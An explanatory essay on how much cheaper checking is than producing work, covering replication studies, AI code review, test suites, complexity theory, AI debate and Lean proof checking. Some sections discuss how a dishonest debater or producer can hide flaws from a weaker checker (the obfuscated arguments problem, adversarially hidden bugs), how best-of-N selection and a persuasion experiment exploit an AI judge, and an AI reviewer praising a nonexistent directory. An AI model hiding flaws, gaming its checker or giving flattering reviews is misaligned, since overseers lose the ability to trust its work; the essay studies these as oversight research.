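# How much cheaper checking is than producing work, in research and in engineering

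## What does it mean to check a piece of work, and how is the cost compared with producing it?

Checking, or verifying, a piece of work means deciding whether it is correct by a stated standard. Producing, or generating, it means making the thing to be checked, such as a proof, program, dataset or finding. The two can take very different amounts of effort, and for some kinds of work checking takes more. Mathematicians and computer scientists have long been interested in this difference. It now matters in practice because AI systems produce proofs, code and papers in bulk, and someone still has to decide which of them to trust.

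A short function that converts dates from one format to another might come with a few hundred tests, each pairing an input with its correct output. Running the tests takes seconds and costs almost nothing, and anyone who runs them again gets the same result. Checking a claim about a drug can require repeating the experiment, because rereading the paper can't settle whether the claim is true. In 2011 a group of researchers reported that cimetidine, an old ulcer medicine, slows the growth of human lung tumours implanted in mice. To check this, Kandela, Aird and Iorns (2017), in *Replication Study*, implanted the cancer cells in new mice, waited for the tumours to reach 100 cubic millimetres, gave some of the animals the drug daily for eleven days and measured the tumours with calipers. Tumours in the treated mice grew to 2.37 times their starting volume, against 3.29 times in mice that received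 only the carrier fluid. These numbers were close to the original ones, but the untreated tumours varied about twice as much from mouse to mouse as they had the first time, and the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. People could therefore still disagree about the drug's effect after the experiment had been repeated.

Each of these checks works from a specification, an explicit statement of what the result must satisfy. For the date function, it is the list of inputs and outputs. For the drug, it was a particular statistical test on tumour volume at day 11, which the team had fixed in advance. The cost ratio, r, is the cost of checking a result divided by the cost of producing it, so checking is cheaper when r is below 1. If the function took a working day to write and its tests run in ten seconds, r is well under a thousandth, ignoring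 for now the labour of writing the tests. For the mouse experiment, r is around 1 and may be higher. The cimetidine study was part of a large cancer biology project. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project's repeats of animal experiments called for a quarter more animals on average than the originals.

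### Why r needs recall beside it

Approving everything unread brings r down to zero, so the ratio means very little without the check's recall, the share of real errors it catches. Ideally, the check's false alarm rate, or how often it rejects correct results, is reported too.

Some AI review comes close to approving everything. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) looks at reviews of instruction files, the documents that tell coding agents how to work in a project. The coding agent OpenCode found 3.9% of the flaws that human reviewers caught, and Claude found 3.2%, although both wrote substantive reviews. One file referred to a directory that did not exist. The human reviewer flagged the error, while OpenCode praised the file for its correct folder structure.

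The ratio r can be misleading in such a case. Suppose a hundred results cost $100 each to produce and ten of them are wrong. A check with 4% recall that costs $1 per result has an r of 0.01. It costs $100 in all and finds 0.4 errors on average, or $250 per error found. A check with 90% recall that costs $20 per result has an r of 0.2. It costs $2,000 in all and finds nine errors, or about $222 per error found. The second check finds errors more cheaply despite its much higher r. Only about 1% of the results that pass it are wrong, compared with nearly 10% for the first check.

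AI review of ordinary code does far better. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the top five findings from Claude Opus 5 covered 71.9% of the known bugs in proposed code changes, at $2.97 and 9.8 minutes per review. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached 78% of that performance at 21% of the cost, which works out to roughly 56% of the known bugs for about 60 cents per review. The better choice depends on how much a missed bug costs later. The known bugs include those found before or after the change went in, but a bug that nobody ever noticed does not lower the score.

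Recall also falls when a checker looks at only part of the work, even if they make no mistakes on that part. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives the example of a document with 40 claims, 2 of them false, from which a reviewer checks 5 at random. The document passes if both false claims are among the 35 left unchecked. The probability of that is 35/40 × 34/39, or about 76%, so the review catches the document only about 24% of the time. If half of all 40-claim documents are bad in this way, a pass raises the probability that a document is sound from 50% to only 57%. By the paper's formula, raising it to 80% takes 5 checks in a document of 10 claims and 40 checks in a document of 80.

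### Money, skilled labour and waiting time

"Cost" covers money, skilled labour and waiting time, and r can differ for each. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had AI agents rebuild the experiments of published machine-learning papers from scratch. A human expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. Researchers with doctoral training, recruited for comparison, worked for 48 hours on an attempt, so r for skilled labour was probably not far from 1. An AI judge did the grading for about $66 and with almost no expert time, but its verdicts were somewhat worse. It scored 0.83 on F1, a measure that drops with both misses and false alarms and reaches 1 for perfect agreement with the experts.

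Waiting time is harder to reduce with money. More funding would not shorten eleven days of tumour growth, and Errington and colleagues report that in the cancer biology project it took 197 weeks on average to get from choosing a paper to having the replication accepted for publication.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts this into an economic model, in which slow feedback and scarce expertise raise the cost of checking while computing power lowers the cost of automated production. Even if the cost of checking stayed the same, r would rise, because the cost of production is its denominator. Halving that cost would double r. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that something like this has happened to scientific papers. Writing a plausible paper used to take so much expertise and time that the effort screened out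 a good deal of unreliable work. AI has weakened that screen without making papers much easier to check.

### Building a checker and using it

The ten-second figure for checking the date function was too low because it left out the time spent writing the tests. Suppose that, for more demanding software, a programmer spends $3,000 worth of time writing a test suite, each run of the suite costs 10 cents, and each candidate version costs $200 to produce. The checking cost per version is then $3,000 divided by the number of versions, plus 10 cents.

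| Versions tested | Checking cost per version | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000.10 | 15 |
| 15 | $200.10 | 1 |
| 100 | $30.10 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | $0.40 | 0.002 |

A programmer who tests one version and discards the suite spends as much on checking that version as it would cost to produce fifteen. If an AI system tests ten thousand versions with the same suite, each check costs 40 cents. The table assumes that the suite stays valid. When the requirements change, part of the $3,000 has to be spent again.

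Published costs of AI checking often leave out the work of building the checker. The $66 in *PaperBench* covers only one use of the grader. Before grading could start, the team had to write a rubric for each paper, a tree of small pass-or-fail requirements. This took several weeks per paper, with help from one of the paper's original authors. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that most real-world tasks have no ready-made checker, and that writing one by hand is slow and expensive. AI can do some of that work. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an AI agent reached 70% of the quality of an expert-built checker in 5% of the time, though it had trouble finding the design decisions that had brought the experts their largest gains.

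Ma observes that an author works out the structure of an argument once, whereas every reader who wants to verify a prose paper has to reconstruct it. A producer can reduce this work by supplying a certificate, which is extra material that makes the result quick to check. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, mentions optimization problems whose solutions come with a certificate that no better solution exists, so a powerful computer might find the answer and a phone could confirm it. A formal proof is also a certificate, since a computer can check it line by line.

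### Meeting the specification and having the right one

A result that passes its check meets the specification, but the specification itself may be wrong, and repeating the check will not reveal that. The date function could pass every test and still fail its users if the programmer who wrote the tests assumed that the day comes first, but the customers write the month first.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) says that every checker anyone can build is only a proxy for what people intend, partly because people often cannot state their full expectations until a counterexample exposes a gap. Some of the faulty tests it describes require the output to contain a typo because the original program contained it. Alperen Keles likewise doubts that two people would ever write the same tests for the same system.

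Reviewers have measured how often tests misjudge solutions. SWE-bench is a collection of real software problems, each with tests, that developers use to score coding agents. According to Zhang and colleagues, 93 programmers screened 1,699 of its tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. That effort produced a cleaned-up set of 500 tasks, but a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong solutions. AI-written checkers seem to err more towards rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, checkers generated by the *Veritas* system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, while the official checkers more often accepted wrong work.

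What counts as a false alarm depends on the specification. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examines 27 cases in which AI reviewers rejected a patch (a proposed code change) that counted as correct. In 18 of them, the reviewer had described a real defect that the official fix shared. These rejections count as reviewer errors in the experiment, but a maintainer of the software might well want to know about the defects.

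The cimetidine result is ambiguous in the same way. The effect did not recur by the statistical test that the team had fixed in advance, but it did by the looser standard of the same direction and a similar size. It was also statistically significant when Kandela and colleagues combined their data with the original data. None of these standards tests whether the drug would help a person with lung cancer.

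### Wei's grouping and "verifier's law"

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) sorts tasks by how long they take to check compared with how long they take to do. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than the few moments needed to check it. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, since the obvious check is to add them again. A diet of bison and broccoli takes much longer to check than to propose, since it would take years to learn whether it benefits the general population.

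Measurements on language models give this some support. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), models had a higher ratio of checking accuracy to solving accuracy on sudoku and on 3SAT, a standard type of logic problem, than on tasks such as multiplying matrices, where a model that checks by redoing the multiplication does as much work as one that solves the problem. (A computer program can check matrix products quickly with a randomised test, so a task's place in the grouping depends partly on which methods the checker can use.) One of Wei's own examples is weaker. A team of engineers needs years to write a website like Instagram, and according to Wei any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see that the photos load but would miss security holes and failures under heavy traffic, so r is tiny in this case partly because recall is low.

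Preparation can move a task from one group to another by making it easier to check. A competition mathematics answer is hard to judge from scratch but trivial with the answer key. Code is tedious to read, but quick to check once someone has written tests with good coverage. Here too, one-off effort reduces the work of each check, though sometimes only partly. For the task of naming a Dutch footballer, Wei notes that a list of famous ones helps, but checking would still take work in many cases.

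Wei concludes that how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which the essay calls verifier's law. This is because training by trial and error requires judging a great many attempts. Wei lists five conditions for verifiability: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks quality closely, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, gives a similar but shorter list, in which an AI system must be able to start over, make many attempts efficiently and get a reward.

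Calling this a "law" overstates the evidence. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI systems have solved them. But benchmarks that are hard to check seldom become popular, as Wei also says, so there are few to compare them with. It still seems right that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to check, because it is hard to imagine training a system on thousands of verdicts if each one takes eleven days and about sixty mice.

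### Errors in a chain of work

In a chain of AI workers, separate AI runs each do one step of a long task and build on the output of the run before. A run may make a silent error, meaning one that goes unnoticed until someone checks, and every later step then builds on that error. If an early run mislabels a dataset, the analysis of that dataset and the paper that relies on it will be wrong, even if the later runs do their part carefully. A checkpoint is a point in the chain where a person or program checks the work so far and, if it passes, saves it as a place to restart from. The benchmark *Multi-step SWE* (2026) checks the work after every step. A coding agent keeps extending its own code, and a separate program tests each addition, usually together with behaviour from earlier steps. Checking that often can be expensive when an AI model does it. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), checking every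 step of a coding run raised the total cost to between two and four times that of working without checks.

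## Is checking always easier than producing?

Complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with its size, has an exact account of one kind of easy check. Suppose a host can invite any of three people, Ann, Ben and Cal, which makes eight possible guest lists, including the empty one. The host must follow rules that can each be met in three ways, such as "Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Cal stays away". Only the list with Cal alone breaks that rule. Seven different rules of this form eliminate seven lists and leave one, say Ann and Cal. Someone looking for that list may have to try all eight, while someone who already has it only needs to check it against the seven rules.

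This is a small case of 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of true-or-false variables satisfies a set of three-part rules like these. A guest list that works is a certificate for the answer "yes". With three guests, checking a list takes only slightly less work than finding one, but each extra guest doubles the number of possible lists and adds very little to the work of checking one. With 100 guests and 400 rules, a checker looks at no more than 1,200 entries, while there are about 10^30 possible lists. A computer that tried a billion lists per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

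NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers all have certificates that are short and quick to check. "Short" and "quick" mean that the length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve within such a time limit. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same.

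A program can confirm that 300 Facebook users are all friends with each other by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every set of 300. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives this example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ but does not expect to see a proof, because it would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails. If P and NP were equal, he observes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the same blog, a computer could in theory efficiently find a formal proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one.

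Even if we knew whether P equals NP, we would learn little about the cost ratio r for a particular job, because the classes concern worst cases and rates of growth. An algorithm that proved them equal could be too slow to use, and everyday software could solve most of the instances people care about even if they differ.

A recent result shows that the theory can change a great deal without changing how much work anyone has to do in practice. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a fixed positive number. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, gives a running time whose exponent grows roughly like n × log log n / √(log n). This exponent grows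 more slowly than n, so the number of extra variables it takes to double the work keeps rising, but the total work still outgrows every fixed power of n. An AI model at Anthropic independently found a similar algorithm with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

The believed gap between solving and checking 3-SAT has therefore narrowed, but it is still wide. The new algorithm brings no improvement for travelling-salesman problems, which are also in NP, and no practical improvement for 3-SAT. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that could fit in a computer's memory.

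### One witness or every case

If the host's friends add an eighth rule that excludes Ann and Cal, no guest list works, and no single list can show this. A checker has to go through all eight lists or find an argument that covers them. One working list is enough to prove that a solution exists, and one crashing input is enough to prove that a program has a bug, but proving that there are none requires covering every case. A thousand inputs that don't crash a program are therefore weak evidence that it has no bugs. If one input in a million triggers a bug, a thousand random tests have about a 0.1% chance of hitting it.

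Some claims that something does not exist have short proofs. For example, the factorisation 221 = 13 × 17 proves that 221 has no divisor between 2 and 12, because 13 and 17 are prime and the only other divisors are 1 and 221. For 3-SAT, nobody knows a general way to prove briefly that no solution exists, and most theorists doubt that such a method exists.

Mathematicians can sometimes cover infinitely many cases with one argument. The statement VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, rules out infinitely many candidate circuits at once, because it implies that no reasonably small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a function of a table of numbers. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on Computational Complexity, reports that Anthropic proved it in November 2026, with a proof that the program Lean had checked. So a claim that something doesn't exist can be easy to check once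 someone has found a proof. But finding the proof may be the hardest part of the work, and a producer who only reports having seen no failures hasn't done that part.

### Why a claim about nature has no certificate on paper

The guest list can be checked from the page alone because its rules are written there too. The claim that cimetidine slows tumour growth, however, depends on what happened to mice in a laboratory. If the laboratory supplies its measurements, a reader can confirm that the statistics follow from them, but not that the numbers came from mice treated as described or that other mice would respond the same way. Photographs and signed instrument logs make data harder to invent, but the reader must then trust the camera and the instrument. Even a simple claim that something exists can require evidence beyond the page. One specimen is enough to establish a new species of beetle,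 but somebody has to examine it to check the claim.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models this formally by treating some sources of information as black boxes, which a checker can query but whose workings nobody can read. The main example is human judgement, but the paper also lists search results and camera and sensor readings. A checker who has the code of a computation can look for a shortcut to the answer, but a checker with a black box has to query it, and each query adds to the work of checking. Experiments fit this description well, and a single one can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

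### Wentworth's halting program and Christiano's reply

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that people who cite P versus NP as a reason to expect checking to be easier than producing are generalising from a selected sample. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't show that checking is easier in general. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. This is easy to do, since a program that prints the number 1 and stops is enough. But no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

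Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, replied that someone who delegates work seldom has to settle the hard cases. A worker asked for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall can make one of 12 inches, which anyone can see is tall enough. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, but the customer can just ask for a taller one. Similarly, if a program searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops only on finding one, the customer doesn't have to work out whether it halts and can ask for a program that obviously does.

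This is a good answer to the halting example, but it changes the specification from "halts" to "obviously halts". The new specification causes false alarms by excluding programs that halt for subtle reasons. These do little harm when obvious solutions are plentiful, but they could be a serious problem in research, where the customer may want a result because nobody has found an obvious route to it.

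A producer can often make checking easier by supplying a certificate with the work. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but there is no known fast way for an ordinary computer to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. The producer already has the primes and can supply them, so the checker only needs to multiply them and test that each is prime. Similarly, the halting program could come with a reason why it halts, such as that it contains no loops.

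Wentworth replied that checking is hard when the checker must be right about every possible input and someone may be looking for one that fools it. Sending back unclear work does not protect against a producer who is good at making bad work look clear. Wentworth also doubted the everyday examples, arguing that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error, and that hardly anyone would agree to review if missing one carried the death penalty. Christiano answered that hardly anyone would write papers under that rule either, and that delegation often requires only a meaningful chance of exposing fraud.

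Christiano's other proposal was to have AI systems look for the flaws. Telling whether a program has a security hole may be extremely hard, but once somebody says where the hole is, confirming it is usually easy, and if the argument is unclear the critic can demonstrate the attack. Christiano cited the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople can recognise many of those tricks fairly quickly after someone points them out. Wentworth thought the lack of known counterexamples was weak evidence, since a flaw that people can't recognise even when shown it would also be hard to recognise as a counterexample. That seems too pessimistic, because some flaws are harder to confirm than others, and researchers can plant flaws and measure how long people take to confirm them, whether an hour or a hundred hours.

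A harder problem for Christiano's proposal is knowing when to stop reviewing. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and a reviewing AI has a 90% chance of finding each one in each round. If programmers fix what it finds and add no new flaws, an average of 2 remain after one round and 0.02 after three. Now suppose 2 of the 20 are of a kind the reviewer never notices. Those 2 will remain after a hundred rounds, even though the reviewer reports finding nothing. An adversary would make sure that all the flaws were of that kind. Recall measured on honest mistakes therefore overestimates recall on flaws that someone has deliberately hidden.

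Wentworth is right that checking a finished product can be harder than producing it, and even impossible, when the product comes with no supporting material. But in much practical work the customer can refuse anything unclear and a capable critic is available, and there Christiano is right that checking is easier. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the critic, particularly whether it can find what an equally able producer has hidden.

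### How a weak judge can check a long computation

Complexity theorists have known since the early 1990s that a weak checker can verify work far beyond its own powers. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a fast checker can verify any computation that fits in a moderate amount of memory, even one that might take exponentially long, by questioning a powerful but untrusted prover. The PCP theorem shows that a producer can rewrite a certificate in a redundant form so that reading three randomly chosen bits gives a meaningful test of it. The rewriting spreads any error over so much of the text that a spot check has a fair chance of finding it.

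Both theorems depend on an exact mathematical definition of the task. They fail when the computation consults a black box, as the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues points out. One way around this is to have two provers compete. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large change to a program might go. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value, and the defender traces the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, a call to a library, and the defender cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. The judge now only has to look up which version is installed.

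*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the judge's effort. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every logic gate in a computation. The other, Bob, either accepts the result or points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads which gate Bob chose and Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. This amounts to log₂(s) + 3 bits for a computation with s gates, or about 33 bits for a billion gates.

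This saves the judge time, but Alice still carries out the whole computation, and Bob has to find the bad gate, which may mean redoing most of that computation. If we count everyone's computing, r could easily be 1 or more, even though the judge does very little. The arrangement is still worthwhile when human attention is much scarcer than computing.

Much of the early theory assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Doubly-efficient debate, the subject of the 2023 paper, removes that assumption. An honest debater needs only somewhat more computation than the task takes, and can win even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults the black box a fixed number of times, however long the computation is. Suppose a plan rests on 1,000 expert judgements at $500 each. Checking them all would cost $500,000, but if the debaters can narrow their dispute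 to a single judgement, settling it costs $500.

This figure covers only the judge's questions. In the theory, the debaters can also consult the black box, which in practice means they have learned to predict what human experts would say. It is less clear how this carries over to experiments. If Alice and Bob can both predict how the mice will respond, a judge can settle their dispute with one well-chosen trial. If neither can, Bob doesn't know which step to challenge, and someone has to run the experiments to find out.

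Doubly-efficient debate also requires the debaters to write out an argument that a human could, with enough patience, check in full. Debaters who expand only the part under challenge write much less, but they run into the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into sub-claims so difficult that the honest debater cannot find the false sub-claim, even when both debaters know there is one. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it had come up in practice.

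In the 2025 protocol, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. He assigns a probability to each of Alice's sub-claims, and Alice has to say where he is wrong. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Bob wins. The cost is again false alarms, because Alice can lose with a correct argument if its conclusion depends on tiny changes in those probabilities. (An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, in the definition of exactly this condition. Three of its present authors later found and fixed it.)

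In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) calculate how much work such checking takes. Suppose a claim is true if most of the papers in a field are correct and support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one paper at random from her two thirds, so he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking one she misdescribed. If Alice had said that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could make it false, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

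Let s be the inverse of Bob's chance, so s is 4 in the first case. It measures how sensitive the argument is to single errors. When each sub-claim rests on further sub-claims, down to d levels, one run of the debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/s^d. If a claim rests on 99 papers and each of those rests on 99 more, there are 9,801 items at the bottom. Each run still has at least a 1 in 16 chance of catching the error, so 48 runs catch it about 95% of the time. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better in general.

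When an argument needs all n of its steps to hold, s equals n and random sampling saves no work. A long project split among many AI workers often has this form. If the final result depends on all 40 earlier steps, a checker who has no idea where the error might be will have to check most of them.

### Measuring the gap in AI models

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) defines it for factual questions. The score for producing is the average probability that the model gives the right answer. The score for checking is a weighted average of how often the model accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones, minus what it would score by always giving the more common verdict. The weights depend on how common wrong answers are.

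Subtracting the score for always giving the same verdict can greatly change how well a model appears to check answers. Suppose a model accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. If half of the answers are wrong, it scores 0.85, which is 0.35 better than always giving the same verdict. If only a tenth are wrong, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89, slightly worse than the 0.90 for approving everything. Without such a correction, part of the measured gap between checking and producing is an artefact, because a random yes-or-no guess is right half the time, while a guess at a name or a number is hardly ever right. The choice of wrong answers also affects the score, since "banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

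Davidson and colleagues trained eight small open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them, but in most cases this gap closed with more training. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to state the old ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern. They could neither recognise nor state obscure or old facts, they were better at recognising than stating facts with more coverage, and the two abilities converged for well-covered facts. The abilities never fully converged for winning lottery numbers, which few people write about.

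In one of their experiments, the models produced answers more reliably than they checked them. After the researchers changed a fact in the training material, the models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to check a statement, they accepted both the new and the old answer. Such a model would be a poor choice for finding outdated claims in a document.

The gap between checking and producing is large when the product is itself a standard for checking. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". Models of increasing size had F1 scores from 0.60 to 0.77 when they judged words one at a time, but only 0.26 to 0.48 when they had to list all the words that fit. On programming tasks, models that were fairly good at judging whether a solution was correct wrote test suites that accepted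 only 19–42% of correct solutions, because the models invented requirements.

These tests allowed no extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.1's gap on the rule-based task fell from 0.26 to 0.01. Extended reasoning helped less reliably with writing test suites, where the gap shrank for a Claude Opus model but not for GPT-5.1. The gap also reversed when the models wrote the rule as a short program instead of applying it themselves. They then scored about 0.99, higher than their score for judging.

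Chen and colleagues also planted errors in answer keys and asked models to find them. The models noticed wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can check a wrong entry by reading what is on the page, but has to think of a missing entry before noticing that it isn't there.

Training can narrow the gap too. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had small models learn from each other's answers to mathematics problems, with no answer key. The models' accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, and the average gap shrank by 26–40%. Together with the earlier finding that models check sudoku better than matrix products, these results suggest that the gap depends on the task, the amount of training and the form of the question. A project manager can't assume that a gap measured on one kind of work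 holds for another.

### Picking the best of many candidates

The usual way to profit from cheap checking is to produce N candidates and keep the one that the checker scores highest. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, derive what this gains in a simple model, where the true quality of the candidates and the checker's scores both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ. The expected quality of the chosen candidate, in standard deviations above the average, is

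ρ × (expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve),

which for very large N approaches ρ√(2 ln N). The square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly.

| Candidates | Perfect checker (ρ = 1) | Imperfect checker (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

An imperfect checker with ρ = 0.5 needs about 570 candidates to match what a perfect one achieves with 10. If each candidate costs $2 to produce, that is $1,140 against $20. Even if the imperfect checks were free, a buyer who wanted this level of quality should be willing to pay up to $112 for each perfect check, or 56 times the cost of producing a candidate (r = 56). A check can cost far more than the work it checks and still save money if the alternative is to produce hundreds of candidates and judge them badly.

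If a checker only passes or fails candidates, producing more of them does not make a candidate that passes more likely to be correct. Suppose 1% of candidates are correct, and the checker passes all of those and catches 95% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it passes 100 correct ones and 495 wrong ones, so a candidate that passes has a 17% chance of being correct. Producing ten times as many candidates makes it more likely that something will pass, but the 17% does not change. Catching 99.9% of the wrong ones would raise it to 91%.

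Results can also get worse as N grows. Reddy and Karmakar tested selection on small programs, where running the program gives the true score. When they selected by running the candidates, average quality rose from 0.08 with one candidate to 0.83 with 2,048. When they used a learned checker based only on surface features, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and had fallen to 0.10 by 2,048. In a larger set of programs, quality levelled off without falling. The bell-curve model can't produce a decline because it treats the checker's errors as random noise. A real checker may consistently overrate some kinds of bad answer, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one. The model can also underestimate how well selection works. Some AI judges of real code had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the test results, yet selecting by their scores gave 74% of a perfect checker's result with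 32 candidates, because they were good at ranking the top few.

Reddy and Karmakar also instructed an AI system to persuade a judge to give higher scores, and it failed. But choosing the answers the judge scored highest from a pool of honest ones produced a gap of 0.53 between the judge's scores and the test results. The pressure that worried Wentworth can therefore arise without an adversary, whenever someone produces many candidates and keeps the one the checker rates highest.

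## What does it cost to check a mathematical proof?

An AI system that tries thousands of candidate proofs has many chances to exploit a checker's mistakes, but in mathematics the checker can be a small program that makes very few. Somebody first has to write the proof in a language the program can read, and this used to take so much work that mathematicians rarely did it.

### How Lean checks a proof

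A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics in such a language and checking it. Most of the recent AI proofs use one called Lean. A Lean file contains definitions of terms such as "prime", along with statements and their proofs. The simplest example in LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* is `theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`. The part between the colon and `:=` is the statement, and `rfl` is the proof, which Lean accepts because both sides compute to the same value.

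In Lean, a small component called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof. To use the lemma "if n is even, then n² is even", a proof must supply a number and a proof that this number is even. The kernel checks that the supplied proof is about the same number, and that the lemma's conclusion is what the next step needs. It does this for every step, however obvious. The kernel checks only the finished proof, so people and AI systems can find the steps by insight or by blind trial. Authors can leave a gap by writing `sorry` in place of a proof, but a Lean command lists everything a theorem assumes, including such gaps.

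The kernel has no way to tell whether a statement says what its author meant. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard writes it in Lean as

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

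This compiles, but it is false, because Lean's ℕ includes zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake does little harm, since anyone who tried to prove the statement would fail. A statement that is true but too weak would be worse. If the Lean version covered only exponents divisible by 4, it would follow from the case n = 4, which Fermat himself proved. The kernel would then accept a short proof of it under the name "Fermat's Last Theorem".

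### The check of the Riemann hypothesis proof

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero. The positions of these zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to the hypothesis, all of them lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane, except the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

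Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any such release. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes them: Does the Lean statement mean the same as the theorem in ordinary language? Does the code compile? Does it prove the advertised theorem? Could the proof be exploiting a kernel bug? By the next day, volunteers had answered all four for Alpöge's proof, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

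The statement was easy to check because Alpöge had taken it from Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people then compiled the code. Compiling a proof can require a large machine. When Buzzard tried to compile Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores.

Code that compiles may still prove something other than the advertised theorem, since a library of 17 million lines could easily contain a theorem with the right name and the wrong content. To rule this out, the volunteers wrote a separate file that held only the theorem's statement and imported only Mathlib. A program called comparator matched this trusted statement against the theorem Alpöge's code proves, and a second tool confirmed the match. To guard against kernel bugs, they ran several independently written checkers on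 an exported copy of the proof, which contained no code that could interfere with the checkers.

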